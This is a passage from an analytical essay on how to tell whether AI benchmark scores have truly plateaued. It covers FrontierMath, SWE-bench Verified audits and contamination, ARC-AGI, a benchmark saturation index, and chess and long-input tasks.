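The effort check can use repeated attempts as well as longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 problems from FrontierMath's three easier tiers. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in an average run, and 46% in at least one of the 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less, from 5.4 percentage points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the last. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 would not get past about 50% however many runs it had. To check this, it had GPT-5 try ten of the unsolved problems 100 more times each, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

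This method separates problems that a model solves unreliably from those it can't solve at all. If later models improve only on the first group, they have become more reliable. Solving problems that no model had solved before is better evidence of new ability. The method works for FrontierMath because its answers are nearly impossible to guess. It wouldn't work for chess puzzles, because someone choosing at random among 30 legal moves has a 66% chance of finding the best one at least once in 32 tries.

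Epoch AI then pooled every run by every model it had tested and found that together they had solved 57% of the problems. It guessed that this figure would stay below 70% however many times the models were rerun. Allowing for faults in up to 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of October 2025. But when Epoch corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, it found errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Faulty problems could therefore account for all of that 20%, so estimating what models can't do requires a good estimate of the highest achievable score.

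Designers can make a weak model look strong by building the solution into its harness. The fourth check therefore needs a harness that works on tasks its designers haven't seen, as GPT-6 Astra's did on the private games of ARC-AGI-3.

In the fifth check, a task counts as learnable if any training method brings a model close to the maximum. If one method fails, another may still work. Bhaskar and colleagues compared Queen, their chess model, with C1-4B, a model of similar size that other researchers had trained on chess reasoning. Queen reached a rating of 2697, while C1-4B lost all 32 games. On ordinary positions from human games, C1-4B avoided a serious mistake 38.8% of the time and Queen 97.1%. Someone who had tested only C1-4B might have concluded that a small language model can't learn to play chess well.

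The last check is whether a model has learned the benchmark instead of the skill. OpenAI checked this on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Older vulnerabilities may appear in training text, so OpenAI built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The new vulnerabilities may be harder, so these drops don't prove that the models had memorized the old ones, but they do show that Astra's perfect score on the original test didn't mean it could attack every known vulnerability.

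### Two gaps that closed

In July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on FrontierMath Tier 4, 6.3%, as Wolf (2025) reports in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. That is three of the 48 problems that Epoch keeps private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro later solved six (13%) and Gemini 3 Pro solved nine (19%).

If we treat these three results as equally spaced, they lie exactly on an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 12 problems, or 25%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March 2026, above that ceiling. It solved only one problem that no earlier model had solved, so most of its lead over earlier models came from more reliably solving problems that at least one of them had already solved.

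Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. After people checked the findings, Epoch released a corrected version in June. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI reports that in September GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the 41 private problems that remained, a score of 97.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%.

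Faulty problems held down the earlier scores, but they can explain only part of the rise. About 30 of the 48 private problems in the old version were sound. Even if every problem the models solved was one of these, o4-mini solved about 10% of the sound problems and GPT-5.4 Pro about 60%. The increase from 10% to 98% within 14 months is far too large for the correction to explain.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 original private problems in Tier 4, along with their solutions, which could raise its models' scores. Epoch AI therefore reports GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the two groups separately. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI can see and 55% of those it can't, so access doesn't seem to have raised its score. The same comparison for Astra would show whether this still holds.

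Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose similarly. Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The best score was 3.0% in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 95.0% for Astra, 92.5% for Sol and about 90% for three Claude models. Since models from two companies reached about the same level, a quirk of one company's training is unlikely to explain the improvement. But puzzles of this type have been public for years, and the ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers trained on similar ones. Models can now solve such puzzles, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice on the format.

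### A false ceiling in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs from real software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the bug, and succeeds if its fix passes tests it can't see. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked like the start of a plateau.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

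The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the description given to the model. In one case, the tests used a function called "get_annotation", so any repair that gave the function a different name failed, even if it worked. In another, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems OpenAI chose to audit. If the other 362 were sound, the flawed ones made up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and a model that solved every sound problem would have scored 83.6%. The best score, 80.9%, was less than three points below that. Gains had slowed mostly because few solvable problems were left, so the slowdown was not evidence that models had reached a limit in programming.

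Two months later, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, above this supposed maximum. If the audit was right, it must have passed at least 20 of the flawed problems. A model can do this by guessing what the tests require or by having seen the answer. OpenAI found evidence that models had seen answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled which version of the software had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description left out. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the original fixes or descriptions of some problems from memory. Flawed tests had made the models appear to stop improving, and memorized answers could then raise their scores even if the models had not improved.

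OpenAI recommended replacing the flawed benchmark with SWE-bench Pro. But the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 of the new benchmark's problems, which found that the tests were often too lenient and barely checked the required behavior. Lenient tests raise scores by letting wrong repairs pass. Measuring how far a model is from the maximum score therefore requires checking the benchmark for both kinds of fault.

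### Gaps that have lasted

FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 are well known partly because their scores rose quickly, so they can't show how often gaps close. A fair way to measure that would be to list every test that the best models failed on a given date, then check how the best models do on all of them a year later.

The closest thing to such a record is a study by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They examined 60 text benchmarks, chosen mainly because developers or researchers used them widely. For each one, they took the scores of the five best models and measured how far apart they were. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and SE the standard error of the difference, then

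saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The index is 1 when the five models have equal scores and approaches 0 as their scores diverge. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

The index depends only on how close the top models' scores are to one another, so models had not necessarily solved the 29 benchmarks. A benchmark where the top five models are all stuck at 40% would also get a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and point out that it is often hard to distinguish from true saturation, because few benchmarks have a reliable estimate of the maximum achievable score.

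The count also depends on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n, so a test with 100 questions counts as having ten. If the best model on that test scores 62% and the fifth-best scores 50%, the index is 0.74, which is "high saturation" despite the 12-point lead. With all 100 questions counted, the index would be 0.05. When the researchers counted every question in every benchmark, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them remained in the same band. Their finding that older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tend to be more saturated is therefore more reliable than the figure of 29.

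Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, so nearly half could still separate the best models. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, as examples that had not saturated despite long exposure. Astra has since scored above 95% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, so at least the ARC-AGI example is out of date. The BIG-Bench Hard example shows only that leading models still scored differently, which can happen while all of them are improving.

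Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written academic questions, is a better candidate for a lasting gap. In OpenAI's comparison of September 2026, Astra scored 57.2% on it with tools, while three Claude models scored between 63.6% and 65.0%. The same models scored above 92% on GPQA Diamond, another set of difficult science questions. Three similar scores from related models are not enough to establish a plateau, and faulty questions might put the true maximum well below 100%, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. The next step would be to audit the questions that every model fails.

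Some weaknesses have lasted in a milder form. Language models have made illegal chess moves for as long as people have tested them, though the best ones now do so in fewer than 1% of their attempts. Whether this counts as a lasting gap depends on whether models are expected to make fewer illegal moves or none at all.

### The checks applied to long inputs and chess

The table applies the six checks to four of the weaknesses. A dash means the studies of that task report no result for that check.

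| Check | Exact recall (MRCR) | Reasoning over long inputs (LEAPS) | Full games of chess | Single chess positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several generations | 36.6%, 74.0%, 73.8%, then 96.3% for OpenAI's models | – | Rating up from 1334 (o3) to 2178 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Up from under 40% to 64%, then a new version |
| True maximum | About 100% | 100% for state tracking, unknown for pattern learning | None; the best engines are far ahead | Probably near 100%; best human score 75% |
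| More effort | Little change for Claude Opus 4.6 | Gains end at about 16,000 tokens for open-weight models | Rating of 623 or 1963 for Gemini 3 Pro | Large gain for GPT-5 |
| Better harness | – | – (but 0.1% to 58% for GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs) | 73% to 97% for o4-mini against a random player | Little overall change |
| Targeted training | – | – | Rating of 2697 for Queen | No serious mistake on 91.6% of tactical puzzles for Queen |
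| Fresh variants after training | – | – | – | – |

Exact recall was a temporary gap, at least on MRCR, since Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 both scored close to the maximum. Claude Opus 4.7's loss of recall shows that a closed gap can reopen in a later model. A test on fresh material, such as real contracts that exist in many drafts, is still missing. If Astra and Muse Spark could find the right draft as reliably as they find the right poem, we could rule out that their high scores came only from practice on MRCR.

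Reasoning over long inputs is missing the most data, because Yen and colleagues released LEAPS only in October 2026 and have tested one round of models. The state-tracking tasks have an unusually clear maximum score. Yen and colleagues note that each step is simple, the amount a model has to remember doesn't grow with input length, and a person with enough time could get everything right. A score no better than a simple strategy's at 512K tokens is therefore a real failure. Since extra reasoning soon stopped helping the open-weight models, this weakness looks more like a plateau than the others do.

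The evidence for a plateau is thin. The leading commercial models ran at medium effort, and no model was allowed to use code. If the next two generations, running at their highest effort, still did no better than simple strategies on the cup game, the case for a plateau would be much stronger. Developers could also help settle the question by training a model on the cup game and then testing it on the coin task, which involves similar tracking in a different setting.

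Pattern learning is harder to judge because nobody knows the highest attainable score. In one LEAPS task, the model predicts which of five roughly equal ranges a market movement will fall into. Random guessing would score about 20%, but so much of the movement is unpredictable that even the best possible forecaster might not score much higher. If scores on such a task stop rising, the main reason may be the market's unpredictability rather than a limit of the model.

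Ratings in full games of chess have no maximum. Kolasani and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that their benchmark could remain in use "without fear of saturation", since they can always make the opponent stronger. This is convenient for comparing models, but anyone who claims a plateau has to say what level the models have failed to reach. Queen is a useful reference because it shows how well even a small language model can play with a chess network's analysis of the board. General models were still about 500 points below Queen in the same tests, though their ratings have risen with almost every generation since 2025.

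Scores on single positions were also rising when Epoch AI changed its test in October, but like the scores of 10%, 20% and 35%, they cover too few model generations to show where the curve will level off. Epoch AI also ran older models on the new version, so the new series can start with several generations. The best human score of 75% isn't a ceiling, because the answers come from an engine far stronger than any person.

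The last row of the table is empty because nobody has trained a model on any of the four tasks, confirmed that its score rose, and then reported how it did on a changed version of the task. Epoch's secret-game puzzles could fill part of that row if a developer said which models it had trained on chess.

### When a closed benchmark leaves the weakness

Models can solve a benchmark and still have the weakness that made it interesting. After SWE-bench Verified, this is a serious objection to any list of solved tests, and other cases seem to support it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness. Astra had nearly solved FrontierMath Tier 4 when Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested it on 68 open problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved two of them (3%), with a budget of $300 per problem.

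In a subtler example from Queen, Bhaskar and colleagues also had each model predict the line of play after its move, and counted how often the whole line was free of serious mistakes.

| Model | First move without a serious mistake | Whole line without a serious mistake | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 91.6% | 68.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 81% |
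| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 79% |

On these 1,000 tactical puzzles, Queen was nine points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first move but only two points ahead on the whole line. After finding a good first move, Queen was less likely than the general models to get the rest right. This may be partly because Queen finds the first move in harder puzzles, where the continuation is harder too. Still, chess training seems to have improved its choice of moves more than its ability to calculate the moves that follow. Someone who saw only the first-move scores would overestimate how much the training had reduced the weakness.

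However, poor results on a harder test don't show that a model lacks the ability an easier one was meant to measure. Bloom chose the 68 problems from 652 open ones, partly for their difficulty, so solving even two of them is a strong result by human standards. The low score on ARC-AGI-3 is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a better harness tripled it.

The objection also needs to be specific enough to test. If critics can attribute any success to training on the benchmark and count any new failure as the old weakness, no result could show that a gap had closed. A critic should say in advance which other task a model would fail if the weakness were still there. For exact recall, that might be finding the right draft among real contracts. For chess, it might be a game with one changed rule, in which a model that has practiced only ordinary chess plays against people who are also new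 to the change. If the model loses much more of its strength than they do, the critic is right about chess, even if the model has a high rating in the ordinary game.
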